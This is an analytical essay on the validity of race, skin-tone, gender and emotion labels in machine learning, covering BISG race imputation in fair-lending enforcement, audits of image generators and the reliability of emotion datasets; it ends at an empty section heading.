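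Recent vision-language models also favour a few typical categories. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), one model classified 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports a much better result, 95.84% accuracy on four ethnic categories, but the classifier was trained on labels from the same dataset, and Khan and Fu's results suggest that such accuracy drops on other datasets.

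### The political history of American categories

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a political status that institutions assign to people, partly on the basis of their bodies, and that American racial categories changed whenever the politics did. If so, better annotation would not produce a true set of racial labels.

From 1790, the United States allowed only a "free white person" to naturalise. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, born in Japan, because he was not "Caucasian". A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, born in Punjab, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white. The 1920 census counted "mulattos", but the 1930 census dropped the category and classified anyone with known African ancestry as "Negro". The same person could therefore be recorded as "mulatto" in 1920 and "Negro" in 1930.

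Benthall and Haynes conclude that a racial label records that somebody classified a person at a certain time and for a certain purpose. They recommend storing those details with each label. They also see a dilemma for developers, because a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality, while one that uses racial categories helps to maintain those categories.

They propose letting a program find groups that live apart or rarely mix, using data on appearance, class and national origin, and then equalising outcomes between those groups. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree about the problem but reject this solution. They argue that employers and police act on race itself, which groups based on where people live may miss. People would also interpret the new groups as races, as many customers of genetic ancestry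 tests already do with their results. A practical drawback is that the program would need a great deal of personal data.

### Several meanings of race

Hanna and colleagues would keep racial labels but require researchers to say what each label measures. They adapt a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth.

| Meaning | Usual measurement | Examples of what it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question about a person's own sense of race | Voting, social networks |
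| Self-classification | Box that a person ticks on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement | Discrimination, racial profiling |
| Reflected race | Question such as "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, unequal health care |

Choosing between self-classified and observed race can change the size of a measured disparity. Suppose 100 people who call themselves Black try to enter a nightclub, and the doorman sees 80 of them, and none of the other customers, as Black. He turns away 30% of the people he sees as Black and 10% of everyone else, so 26% of those who call themselves Black are refused (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%). A study based on self-classification would find a gap of 16 percentage points from other customers, but the doorman's rule creates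 a gap of 20. For a study of health in the same community, self-classification could be the better choice.

Administrative records often leave it unclear what a race label means. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. ProPublica took each defendant's race from the records of a Florida sheriff's office. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had assigned race, but he didn't know. Elsewhere, some police ask people their race, while others copy it from other records or decide by sight.

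### Recorded race and people's own answers

Recent comparisons show that the source of a racial label matters most for people in small or mixed groups. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (2026) linked the health records of 5.86 million Americans to Census Bureau data. The two sources recorded a different race or ethnicity for 8.0% of them, and disagreement was especially common in the smallest groups. The rate fell to 5.4% when a partial match counted for multiracial people, so some of the disagreement probably came from forms that allowed only one answer.

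*Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (2025) compared records from a children's hospital in Kansas City with a survey covering 561 patients. In the survey, 26.8% of patients had two or more races or ethnicities, compared with 11.6% in the records. The share listed as only White or only Black was higher in the records.

A model can be accurate overall and still perform poorly for particular groups. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), language models guessed authors' race from the text of their posts. Claude, the only model that answered often enough to assess, was right 79% of the time, but 79% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have done about as well. Claude correctly identified 96% of the White authors and did little better than chance for the others. Names are more informative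 than posts. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), language models matched self-reported race in up to 84.7% of cases, compared with 68.2% for a standard method based on surname and address.

Self-reported race also has limits as a standard. Diano and colleagues warn that Brazilian politicians may choose a racial category partly because of electoral quotas and public funding. Some American research has found that people change their stated race after going to prison or receiving welfare, though critics attribute this to measurement error.

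### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

These difficulties have led many researchers to label skin tone instead. Buolamwini and Gebru did so when they tested gender classifiers, because they considered racial categories unstable. The amount of light skin reflects can be measured, which seems to give annotators a firmer basis for their labels.

Some skin tone labels use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not to record its colour. The scale classifies people by features such as skin and hair colour and how easily they burn. It originally had four types, and two darker ones were added later. Critics say that it still distinguishes light skin better than dark skin.

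The Monk scale is a colour chart of ten skin tones. Ellis Monk, who studies social perception and inequality at Harvard University, designed it to cover a wider range of tones without giving annotators too many options. Annotators choose the patch or shaded sphere that best matches the person.

### How well annotators agree on skin tone

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested the Monk scale on photographs of 19 people who together covered all ten tones. Monk, a co-author, set the reference label for each person. The researchers chose one well-lit photograph of each person and a matching one in different lighting.

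Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States labelled these pictures. The researchers preferred photographers to dermatologists, who in a pilot had tried to estimate the colour of skin under clothing. The Indian photographers' median label was within one step of Monk's for 88.9% of the pictures, and the Americans' was for 83.4%. The two groups differed significantly on three pictures. The paper shows two of these in detail, and for both the Indian photographers tended to choose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7.

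Trained crowdworkers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then labelled all 1,515 images, with five people per region labelling each image. Their combined median was within one step of Monk's label for all but one of the 19 people. Agreement within each region, measured by the intraclass correlation (where 1 means identical ratings), was between 0.86 and 0.94. Labels again differed systematically by region, as they also did for 86,809 faces in ordinary web photographs.

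Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators from each of at least five regions for difficult pictures, instead of the usual three annotators in total. For good pictures, one per region is probably enough. They also suggest training annotators on examples from the whole scale and, if a product is meant for one region, considering annotators from that region.

Annotators do agree on skin tone, but less precisely than the reported figures suggest. Counting ratings within one step of each other as agreement is generous on a ten-step scale, although random ratings would meet that standard only about 28% of the time. The intraclass correlation is also high whenever a sample runs from very light to very dark, because even rough ratings then separate most people. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.939 for the Monk scale, yet its annotators chose exactly the same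 tone only 38.8% of the time and were within one step 88% of the time. Such labels can distinguish light from dark skin, but a comparison of tone 4 with tone 5 would mostly reflect who did the labelling.

### The effect of race on skin tone ratings

Monk's labels are one person's judgement. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) used a physical standard. They measured skin with a colorimeter, which lights a small patch and records its colour, and asked 1,523 people to rate photographs of eight others, four of whom identified as Black and four as White.

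Raters placed Black people about two steps darker on the Monk scale than White people with the same measured skin lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this. The effect equals 17.6 units of lightness, and the study's volunteers spanned only about 40. The test used only eight faces, so some other feature might account for part of the effect. But a larger test, in which 1,747 people rated their own skin, found a smaller effect in the same direction.

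Annotators' own race may also affect the labels they assign. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) cites data from the 1990s in which White interviewers recorded Black respondents' skin as darker than Black interviewers did.

A program that measures skin tone from pixel colour avoids these social influences, but its results depend on the camera. In Cook and colleagues' photographs, the same faces were on average 21.7 units darker with one camera than with another. Human ratings shifted by the equivalent of less than four units, so people corrected for most of the difference. Unless developers can measure people's skin tone in person, they have to choose between human labels that partly reflect race and automatic labels that partly reflect lighting.

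### What skin tone can replace in a fairness test

Skin tone is the right variable when a failure depends on how skin reflects light, as in photography, dermatology and pulse oximetry, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026), the odds that annotators had marked redness were about 83% lower for dark skin than for light skin with the same disease. Racial labels would show that pattern less clearly because each race includes many skin tones.

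For the same reason, skin tone cannot stand in for race. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) compared the two for 258 players in a study of referees' decisions. Human raters and a FairFace classifier agreed almost perfectly on who was Black (a kappa of 0.948). Measured lightness ranged from about 21 to 70 for the Black players and from 42 to 77 for the rest, so the two groups overlapped between about 42 and 70. Lighting must explain some of the overlap, but lightness alone was not enough to recover the racial labels.

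A test based on skin tone would also miss discrimination that works through names, accents or addresses. It could put Koreans and Icelanders in one group, so a face recogniser that confused Korean faces might pass the test. But racial labels hide differences within a race, such as the better treatment that lighter-skinned Black Americans receive in schools and courts. An image generator could produce many people whom observers see as Black and give nearly all of them the same skin tone. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) therefore measures both race and skin tone.

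### Finding discrimination without racial labels

Racial labels are unreliable, but without them disparities can go unnoticed. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe how American health authorities asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms of COVID-19, but many state and local agencies left it out, which at first obscured how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. Leaving race out of a program's inputs, as COMPAS did, does not prevent disparities, because other inputs correlate with race.

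Race labels can reveal gaps in accuracy that an overall figure hides. A face recognition model tested on Brazilian politicians identified the right person in 95.4% of all video frames. In clear frames it was nearly always right, whatever the politician's declared race. In the worst frames it was most accurate for white politicians and least accurate for those in the "yellow" and indigenous categories. This ranking depends on the task, however, since accuracy was highest for indigenous politicians when the task also included people missing from the reference photographs.

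This is a strong argument for having racial labels in a test set, but a much weaker one for building classifiers that assign race to anyone in a photograph, since a developer can test a product on volunteers who have stated their own race. Andrus and Villeneuve consider self-identification the most accurate and least privacy-invasive source of labels, but many people decline to answer, and European data protection law permits collecting such data only under strict conditions. Labels assigned by others record identity less accurately, but Andrus and Villeneuve see a use for them in small test sets when the suspected discrimination is based on appearance.

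Broad categories can conceal discrimination too. Participants in FHIBE, the consent-based dataset by Xiang and colleagues, report their ancestry by world region and can give several answers. Only the broadest level is compulsory, so an Egyptian and a Nigerian may both be listed as "Africa". A product that failed only for Filipinos could look fair in a test with a single Asian category, especially if most of the faces in that category were Korean.

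## Predicting gender and race to measure discrimination

A company testing a face recogniser can recruit volunteers who state their own race, but investigators cannot do this for a bank's past car loans. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with mortgages as the main exception. The ban makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also leaves investigators without the data they need to detect discrimination. They therefore predict each borrower's race and use the predictions to compare groups, which is called imputation.

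The strongest case for classifying people by gender and race is its use in measuring discrimination. The predictions help expose unfair treatment, and in principle nobody has to act on any individual prediction.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 for use with health records. It starts from the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

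P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σₖ P(k | s) × P(g | k).

P(r | s) is the share of people named s who gave race r in the census. P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r in the country who live in area g. The sum in the denominator runs over every racial category k, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two categories, and 40% of people named Carver are Black and 60% are White. One neighbourhood is home to 0.020% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its White population. The product for Black is 0.40 × 0.020 = 0.008 and the product for White is 0.60 × 0.005 = 0.003, so a Carver who lives there is Black with probability 0.008/0.011, or about 0.73. If the two shares were swapped, the probability would be 0.14.

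The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), a white paper from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives an example of how this could fail, in which Black people named Jones favour a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people and other Joneses do. BISG also relies on census figures that come from people's own answers, so it estimates self-classified race, whereas a car dealer reacts to the race he observes.

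### Group averages and individual borrowers

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 borrowers, half live in a neighbourhood where BISG gives each of them a 0.8 probability of being Black, and half in one where it gives 0.2. The probabilities are correct, so 800 people in the first neighbourhood and 200 in the second are Black. Dealers add $250 to the cost of a Black borrower's loan and $100 to a White borrower's.

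An investigator who doesn't know anyone's race sees only the averages, $220 in the first neighbourhood and $130 in the second. The average rises by $90 as the probability rises by 0.6. At that rate, a rise in probability from 0 to 1 gives a gap of $90/0.6 = $150, which is the true gap.

Suppose the investigator wants to send refunds. Paying everyone in the first neighbourhood would compensate 200 White borrowers who are owed nothing and miss 200 Black borrowers in the second. Treating the first neighbourhood as Black and the second as White would also wrongly shrink the estimated gap between the groups to $90.

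The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications, for which lenders must report race. In 95% of random pairings of a Black applicant with an applicant of another race, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black. The corresponding figure for Native American and multiracial applicants was only 68%. Adding up the probabilities gave an estimate of 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 that lenders had reported. The CFPB suggests that such errors arise because mortgage applicants are whiter than the general population that the census describes.

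Its counts also show what happens when somebody turns the probabilities into yes-or-no labels.

| Rule for labelling an applicant Black | Applicants labelled Black | Share of these who were not Black | Share of Black applicants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 50% | 9,714 | 27% | 40% |
| Probability of at least 80% | 5,210 | 11% | 61% |

A stricter cut-off makes fewer false identifications but misses more Black applicants, and no cut-off makes the labels reliable enough for decisions about individuals. But when Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, also checked BISG against reported race on mortgages, it predicted race better than surname or address alone.

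### The Ally settlement

When Americans finance a car through a dealer, the lender often sets a minimum interest rate based on the borrower's risk, lets the dealer mark it up, and shares the extra revenue with the dealer. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally, one of the largest such lenders, to pay $80 million to Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers, plus $18 million in penalties. The agencies concluded that more than 235,000 of these borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. According to the Department of Justice, the average victim paid $200 to $300 extra over the life of the loan. American Banker reported that Ally agreed to the settlement but denied the allegations.

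The loan data did not record race, so the case depended on imputing it. Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, objected that the CFPB could not know which borrowers were minorities and would end up writing to many who were not. This is a fair objection to using imputed race to choose who gets paid, but it doesn't refute an estimate of the average gap.

The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), the lenders' trade association, commissioned a broader critique, *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), which studied about 8.2 million car-loan contracts and called BISG conceptually flawed and prone to bias. Baines and Courchane argued that BISG's errors probably exaggerated the disparities, and that the differences in markup were "largely explained" after adjusting for those errors and for market conditions. NADA, the car dealers' association, cites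 their study as finding that the CFPB's method overestimated the number of African Americans by 41%, about twice the error in the CFPB's own mortgage test. Baines and Courchane had compared BISG with commercial demographic data and could not reproduce the CFPB's measure from its published code, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021). The two error figures therefore come from different populations and were measured in different ways.

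Counting too many people as Black inflates the number of victims and therefore the total compensation, but not necessarily the gap per borrower. Ordinary misclassification tends to shrink that gap, as in the example with the two neighbourhoods. The charge of exaggeration is more plausible if the errors are linked to the price.

Suppose dealers in the first neighbourhood charge everyone $160 and dealers in the second charge everyone $100. Black borrowers pay $36 more on average, because more of them live in the expensive neighbourhood. But the investigator's calculation gives $60/0.6 = $100, nearly three times the actual difference. Errors can also hide discrimination. If dealers charge $250 to Black borrowers in the mostly White neighbourhood and $100 to everyone else, Black borrowers pay $30 more on average, but the calculation shows them paying $50 less.

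Baines and Courchane recommended adjusting for metropolitan area, new or used car, broad credit tier and month of the loan. These adjustments can remove errors of the first kind, but whether to make them is partly a legal and moral question. If a lender's policy lets dealers charge more in Black neighbourhoods, comparing borrowers within each neighbourhood will not show what the policy costs Black borrowers.

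They also wanted everyone who received settlement money to prove that they belonged to a protected group, and any calculation of harm to leave out borrowers with less than a 50% probability of belonging to one. Checking with people before paying them is sensible, because their own answers are better evidence than a surname. The 50% rule is harder to defend, because it would have excluded two in five Black applicants in the CFPB's mortgage data.

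In May 2018 Congress and the president cancelled the CFPB's 2013 guidance on car loans but left the underlying law unchanged. Lanning later analysed millions of loan records from several lenders in *Testing Models of Economic Discrimination Using the Discretionary Markup* and again found that Black customers paid higher markups on average. Lanning also used survey measures of prejudice and, in an article for the Chicago Fed, identified dealers' racial animus as the likely cause. In *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023), AFSA replied that these results conflicted with Baines and Courchane's and that proxies such as BISG can be flawed. Comparing markups with local attitudes adds some evidence beyond the imputed labels but still requires them.

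### Dong and Wang's argument

Gender raises a further problem because many critics think predicting it is wrong even when the prediction is accurate. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) accept this criticism but still defend some uses of imputation.

1. A gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and every gender prediction does so to some degree.
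2. Whether a prediction is legitimate is a separate question from whether it yields a valid measurement.
3. Discrimination against women often acts on perceived gender, which observers create and a model can estimate.
4. Discrimination against trans and non-binary people largely concerns gender identity, which no model can validly impute.
5. Therefore an imputation can be illegitimate and still measure discrimination against women, while missing discrimination against trans and non-binary people.

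Legitimacy here means that a prediction deserves social authority. Dong and Wang think an illegitimate prediction should not override a person's own account of their gender. Like Keyes, they think that even a correct guess treats gender as something for others to decide. They add that predictions reinforce norms about how women and men look, and that most labelling schemes leave some people out. However, they stop short of ruling out all gender prediction. They borrow the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between restricting a right, which always needs a justification, and violating it, which means restricting it without one.

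The second premise is the easiest to accept. Dong and Wang imagine an oppressive state whose algorithm correctly identifies the people the state wants to mistreat, and the algorithm's accuracy doesn't give the state any right to use it.

The third and fourth premises draw on the trans writer Julia Serano, who distinguished two kinds of sexism in 2007. Traditional sexism ranks men and masculinity above women and femininity. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes transphobia and homophobia. A trans woman may suffer both at once. A man who harasses a non-binary person in the street because he takes them for a woman is acting on perceived gender, regardless of how the person identifies. A label for perceived gender is therefore closer to the cause of the harassment than a self-reported one.

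The right label therefore depends on the question, as Dong and Wang illustrate with four studies of employment.

| Source of the gender label | Valid use | Invalid use |
|---|---|---|
| People's own reports (legitimate) | Differences in wages | Discrimination by online recruiters |
| Imputation from online photographs (illegitimate) | Discrimination by online recruiters | Differences in wages |

The table's distinctions are too sharp. Most people's perceived gender matches their identity, so self-reports would still reveal much of the recruiters' discrimination, though the measured effect would be somewhat smaller. Wages depend on years of decisions by employers who were also acting on appearances. In the table's caption, Dong and Wang make the more cautious and defensible claim that self-reports "may lead to less valid measurements" of online discrimination.

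An audit that imputes binary gender can miss discrimination against non-binary people. Suppose a company receives applications from 480 women, 480 men and 40 non-binary people, and hires 20% of the women, 20% of the men and none of the non-binary applicants. If a model labels half of the non-binary applicants "female" and half "male", the hiring rate for both labels is 96 out of 500, or 19.2%. The audit finds no gap, although the company rejected every non-binary applicant. Dong and Wang allow that a model might detect visible departures from gender norms and so measure some oppositional sexism, but this would not reveal discrimination against people whose appearance conforms to those norms.

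Many readers will resist the first premise because its definition is so broad that a table of estimated averages and an alarm on a bathroom door are both illegitimate, differing only in degree. They could reasonably answer that someone who reports how a thousand people look to recruiters isn't claiming authority over any of them. This disagreement affects how much justification an audit needs before it starts, but it doesn't affect the rest of the argument, because the claim about validity does not depend on the claim about legitimacy.

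### Generated images, film and personal names

Dong and Wang apply their argument to three kinds of audit. The easiest to justify is the audit of image generators, which tend to depict doctors as men and nurses as women. The people in generated pictures do not exist, so a label cannot insult them or contradict their identity, and perceived gender is the only gender to measure. The labels still reinforce ideas about what a woman looks like. Some auditors avoid direct classification by comparing each generated picture with clusters of reference images, but Dong and Wang doubt that anyone can avoid prediction entirely.

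Researchers have used face classifiers on individual film frames to compare the screen time of women and men. Perceived gender is relevant to what audiences see, but audiences also hear voices and dialogue, which these classifiers ignore. One study added an "androgynous" label that meant either that people of several genders were on screen or that the model's prediction was uncertain, so it could not be used to count androgynous characters. Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and consulting biographies or character descriptions would probably be more valid. But biographies and character descriptions give different information, since an actor's gender may differ from the character's, and using software to identify the actors raises the worries about face recognition again.

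Personal names are the hardest case. Researchers infer gender from names to study who publishes papers and who gets cited. Gautam and colleagues (2024) consider this ethically unacceptable for real people. They also argue that it is often invalid, because names do not map neatly onto genders and researchers mix up sex, identity and perception. Dong and Wang agree about the ethics but think that a narrower target, "perceived gender based on name", can answer much of the validity objection. This target is suitable for studying decisions by people who may know only a person's name, such as a recruiter reading a CV or a scholar choosing what to cite, but not for counting how many women work in a field.

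Dong and Wang argue that the perceptions measured should usually be those of the people who might discriminate. To study hiring, they would ask recruiters to label names or CVs, and train and test the model on those labels. Perceptions also vary by culture. "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish, but in romanised Chinese it is also the spelling of a character common in women's names. A model trained on Spanish names would mislabel many Chinese women. If employers also treated Chinese applicants differently, the model's errors would correlate with the outcome under study, and averaging over more people would not remove the resulting bias.

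Dong and Wang recommend using a model's probabilities instead of assigning each person to a single category, because earlier studies found that this brings estimates of disparity closer to those from self-reported data. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, which an auditor can check by collecting self-reports from some of the people being classified.

### Two audits of image generators

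Two audits from 2025 measured perceived gender in generated pictures, one with models as the observers and one with the researchers themselves.

Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, studied whether a noun's grammatical gender affects the people image generators depict. They chose 200 nouns in five languages whose grammatical gender conflicts with the gender stereotype, such as the feminine French noun *une sentinelle* ("guard"). Three generators produced 28,800 images from prompts with these nouns and their English and Chinese translations. Three vision-language models then labelled each image "male", "female" or "neither". If no two models agreed, the image also counted as "neither". With grammatically masculine nouns, 73% of the people were male, compared with 22% for the same concepts in English.

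These percentages exclude the "neither" images, which made up 0.4% of the images from English prompts, 5.1% from the gendered languages and 8.9% from Italian. Excluding them does not explain the main result. When the generator Flux was prompted with masculine Italian nouns, 86% of the classified images showed men. Counting every "neither" image as a woman would lower that to 77%, still far above the 14% for the English prompts. But "neither" covers both images of androgynous people and images the models disagreed on, and leaving it out removes the images that might depict people outside the two categories.

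Agreement between the models can also come from a shared bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that such models mostly answer "male" when they have to guess the gender of an obscured figure. Saeed and colleagues gave the models a third option, which should reduce this problem. They also compared the same concepts across languages, so a tendency to label every guard male would affect both sides of the comparison. They report over 93% agreement in a check of 500 images, but do not say who judged the images.

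In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) classified the people in 15,000 generated images as male or female by eye. Six image generators had depicted five hospital professions from prompts that asked for a plain, "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" portrait. The four researchers reported seeing no androgynous figures. When a surgical mask or cap hid the usual cues, they voted, and every vote was unanimous. They replaced 68 images that showed either no people or both a man and a woman.

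Their method measures human perception directly, but only that of four researchers at one French university. They don't report how often the four would have agreed if each had sorted the images alone. A unanimous vote on a masked surgeon may reflect a shared expectation that surgeons are men. Unlike Saeed and colleagues, they compared different professions, so that expectation would distort the result.

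The authors' expectations about each profession could hardly explain their largest findings. They judged all 3,000 nurses to be women, and a few mistakes would not change the overall result. For surgeons, one generator, FLUX.1-dev, produced 5% men when the prompt asked for a "beautiful" portrait and 67% when it asked for a "corporate" one. The profession was the same, so expectations about surgeons cannot account for the difference.

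Either method is good enough for differences this large. A gap of a few points would need more care. The best observers would then be a sample of the people who will see the pictures, such as patients who read a hospital's leaflets, and they would need the option of giving an answer other than "male" or "female".

### Objections to predicting and to refusing

Opponents of all gender prediction argue that even a well-meant audit entrenches the categories it uses, an argument Dong and Wang take seriously. People can argue about what a woman looks like and change their views, but a model's decision boundary stays the same until a developer changes it. People also use tools for purposes other than the original one. Elliott and colleagues developed BISG to study racial disparities in health care, but an advertiser could use the same formula to target individuals. Publishing only group estimates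 does not prevent such targeting once the software is available.

If investigators had refused on principle to predict borrowers' race, they would have had no way to test for a racial gap in Ally's markups, since the lender could not ask borrowers their race. Dong and Wang warn that a company can use doubts about statistical validity to escape scrutiny, and they describe the attacks on the CFPB as attempts to do this. They may be right about the attackers' motives, but that does not refute the criticisms, and BISG did overcount Black applicants in the CFPB's own test.

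Dong and Wang would permit imputation only when it brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative can provide and the auditor minimizes the harm. This rules out many current uses, since an employer can survey its staff and a journal can ask its authors. The case for imputation is much stronger when auditing generated images, because there is nobody to ask. Imputation does little to help measure discrimination against trans and non-binary people, because the imputed labels rarely show who they are. Researchers who want to measure this discrimination usually have to ask people about their gender and offer more than two answers.

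## Emotion labels for faces

People can usually tell a researcher their gender or race, but a researcher who downloads a stranger's photograph cannot ask what the stranger was feeling. The labels in emotion datasets therefore mostly come from observers or from the search terms used to find the picture. Companies have nevertheless sold emotion classifiers as detectors of what people feel. Whether classifiers can detect this depends on how closely facial expressions match feelings, which psychologists have disputed for decades.

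### How emotion datasets are made

In early datasets such as Cohn-Kanade, volunteers in a laboratory posed a short list of emotions, usually the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Posing produces clear pictures with an obvious label, but volunteers pose what they think an emotion looks like. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency.

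Researchers later built FER-2013, a dataset described in *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), by searching Google for faces with 184 emotion words such as "blissful" and "enraged". They sorted the results into Ekman's six emotions plus "neutral", and people removed pictures that did not fit. Each label therefore began as a search term. Ian Goodfellow, who helped prepare the data, found that human guesses matched these labels about 65% of the time. A later group of annotators, in *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016), matched 58.2%, even though they could see a running score. The winning program in the original contest reached 71.2%, better than people did, but possibly only because it had learned the quirks of Google's results.

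Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) built *AffectNet*, a much larger dataset, by sending 1,250 queries in six languages to three search engines and hiring twelve annotators to label 450,000 of the pictures. The annotators chose from eight expressions (Ekman's six, contempt and neutral) or marked the picture "none", "uncertain" or "non-face". They also scored valence (how positive or negative the emotion seemed) and arousal (how excited or calm). Each annotator had a tutorial and three training sessions, but the budget covered only one annotator per picture.

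To measure agreement, two annotators independently labelled 36,000 of the pictures. They chose the same category for 60.7%.

| Label from one annotator | Other annotator agreed (%) | Most common other label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 79.6 | Neutral (6.3) |
| Sad | 69.7 | Neutral (11.8) |
| Disgust | 67.6 | Anger (13.1) |
| Surprise | 66.5 | Fear (14.0) |
| Anger | 62.3 | Neutral (8.1) |
| Fear | 61.1 | Surprise (15.3) |
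| Neutral | 50.8 | None (11.1) |
| None of the eight | 9.6 | Neutral (22.6) |

The annotators agreed more on valence (a correlation of 0.82) than on arousal (0.57). Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, later had 13 people relabel difficult AffectNet faces. Their valence ratings also agreed very well, but their emotion labels shifted towards "neutral" and "happy". Some of the original labels therefore probably reflect the habits of a single annotator.

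The double-labelled pictures became AffectNet's test set, which needed one label per picture. Where the annotators disagreed and one of them had chosen the emotion in the search query, Mollahosseini and colleagues used that label. They chose the labels for about 12% of the test set this way. For another 28% they picked one of the two labels at random, so a model could not work out from the picture which label would count as correct. The search query was also a poor way to settle disagreements. Annotators labelled 4% of the pictures from queries for fear as "fear" and 28.6% as "happy".

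RAF-DB has far more labels per picture. According to *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019), 315 annotators took a one-hour tutorial and then gave each of nearly 30,000 Flickr pictures about 40 labels. Having so many labels removes most accidental errors, but not assumptions that the annotators shared or learned from the tutorial. The sample of people is also uneven, at 77% Caucasian, 15% Asian and 8% African-American according to *THIN* (2020).

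### Perceived expressions sold as feelings

Some dataset creators are clear about what their labels record. *RAF-AU Database* (2020) relies on human perception partly because the emotional state of people in downloaded pictures is unknown. A label of "angry" therefore means that observers thought the face looked angry. Such labels are the right target for finding cheerful-looking pictures in a wedding album.

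Microsoft went further in describing its emotion service. It promised to detect what a person was feeling and called the emotions on its list "cross-culturally and universally communicated" (quoted in Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*). Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion and gender labels, but some researchers still infer feelings from appearance. *VAD-Net* (2025) uses FER-2013 to train a system for reading students' faces during online lessons, on the grounds that both the students' expressions and the web pictures are natural and unposed. Even if they are, the labels record how strangers' faces looked to other people, while a teacher would want to know whether a student is actually frustrated.

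The labels measure perceived expression, but the product's claim is about emotion, which raises a question of construct validity. Observers' labels could still measure emotion well if faces reliably revealed it and observers could read those faces.

### Basic emotions and constructed emotions

Basic emotion theory, which Ekman developed from the 1960s onwards, gives a reason to expect this. It holds that humans evolved a small set of emotions, each with its own biological mechanism and characteristic facial expression. People may hide or exaggerate an expression to follow local manners, so the theory does not predict that every angry person will scowl. Newer versions also allow the expressions of one emotion to vary around a typical form. But people anywhere should be able to recognise the typical form, and a classifier should be able to learn it.

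Ekman's best-known evidence that facial expressions of emotion are universal comes from Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts how he asked members of a remote community to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the intended emotions with high accuracy, and the community recognised Americans' posed faces. In a 2014 survey by Ekman, 119 of the 149 emotion researchers who replied saw compelling evidence for universal signals of emotion in the face or voice.

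Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, defends the theory of constructed emotion. In this theory, the brain assembles each instance of an emotion to suit the situation, using concepts learned from language and culture. One angry person may scowl, another may cry, and a third may smile while planning revenge, and these episodes need not share a brain circuit. On this account, anger is real but has no standard facial expression. Training a classifier on more cropped faces would not help much, because the images would still leave out the situation that gives a scowl its meaning.

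Part of the dispute concerns how psychologists test emotion recognition. In many experiments, participants see a posed face and choose from a short list of emotion words. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, about 85% of Westerners choose the expected word. When Americans have to supply a word themselves, fewer than 50% give the expected one. The list lets people find the answer by elimination. Someone who sees only that a face looks unpleasant can rule out "happy" and perhaps "surprised", and then has a fair chance of guessing the expected word from those left.

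Studies that let people in small, remote societies answer in their own words fit this explanation. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) summarises these studies as finding that cultures agree on valence and arousal but not on specific emotion words. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in Tanzania, also found little evidence that emotions are recognised universally. Annotators of standard emotion datasets choose from a list too, so these datasets have the same weakness as the word-list experiments.

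### How often people scowl when angry

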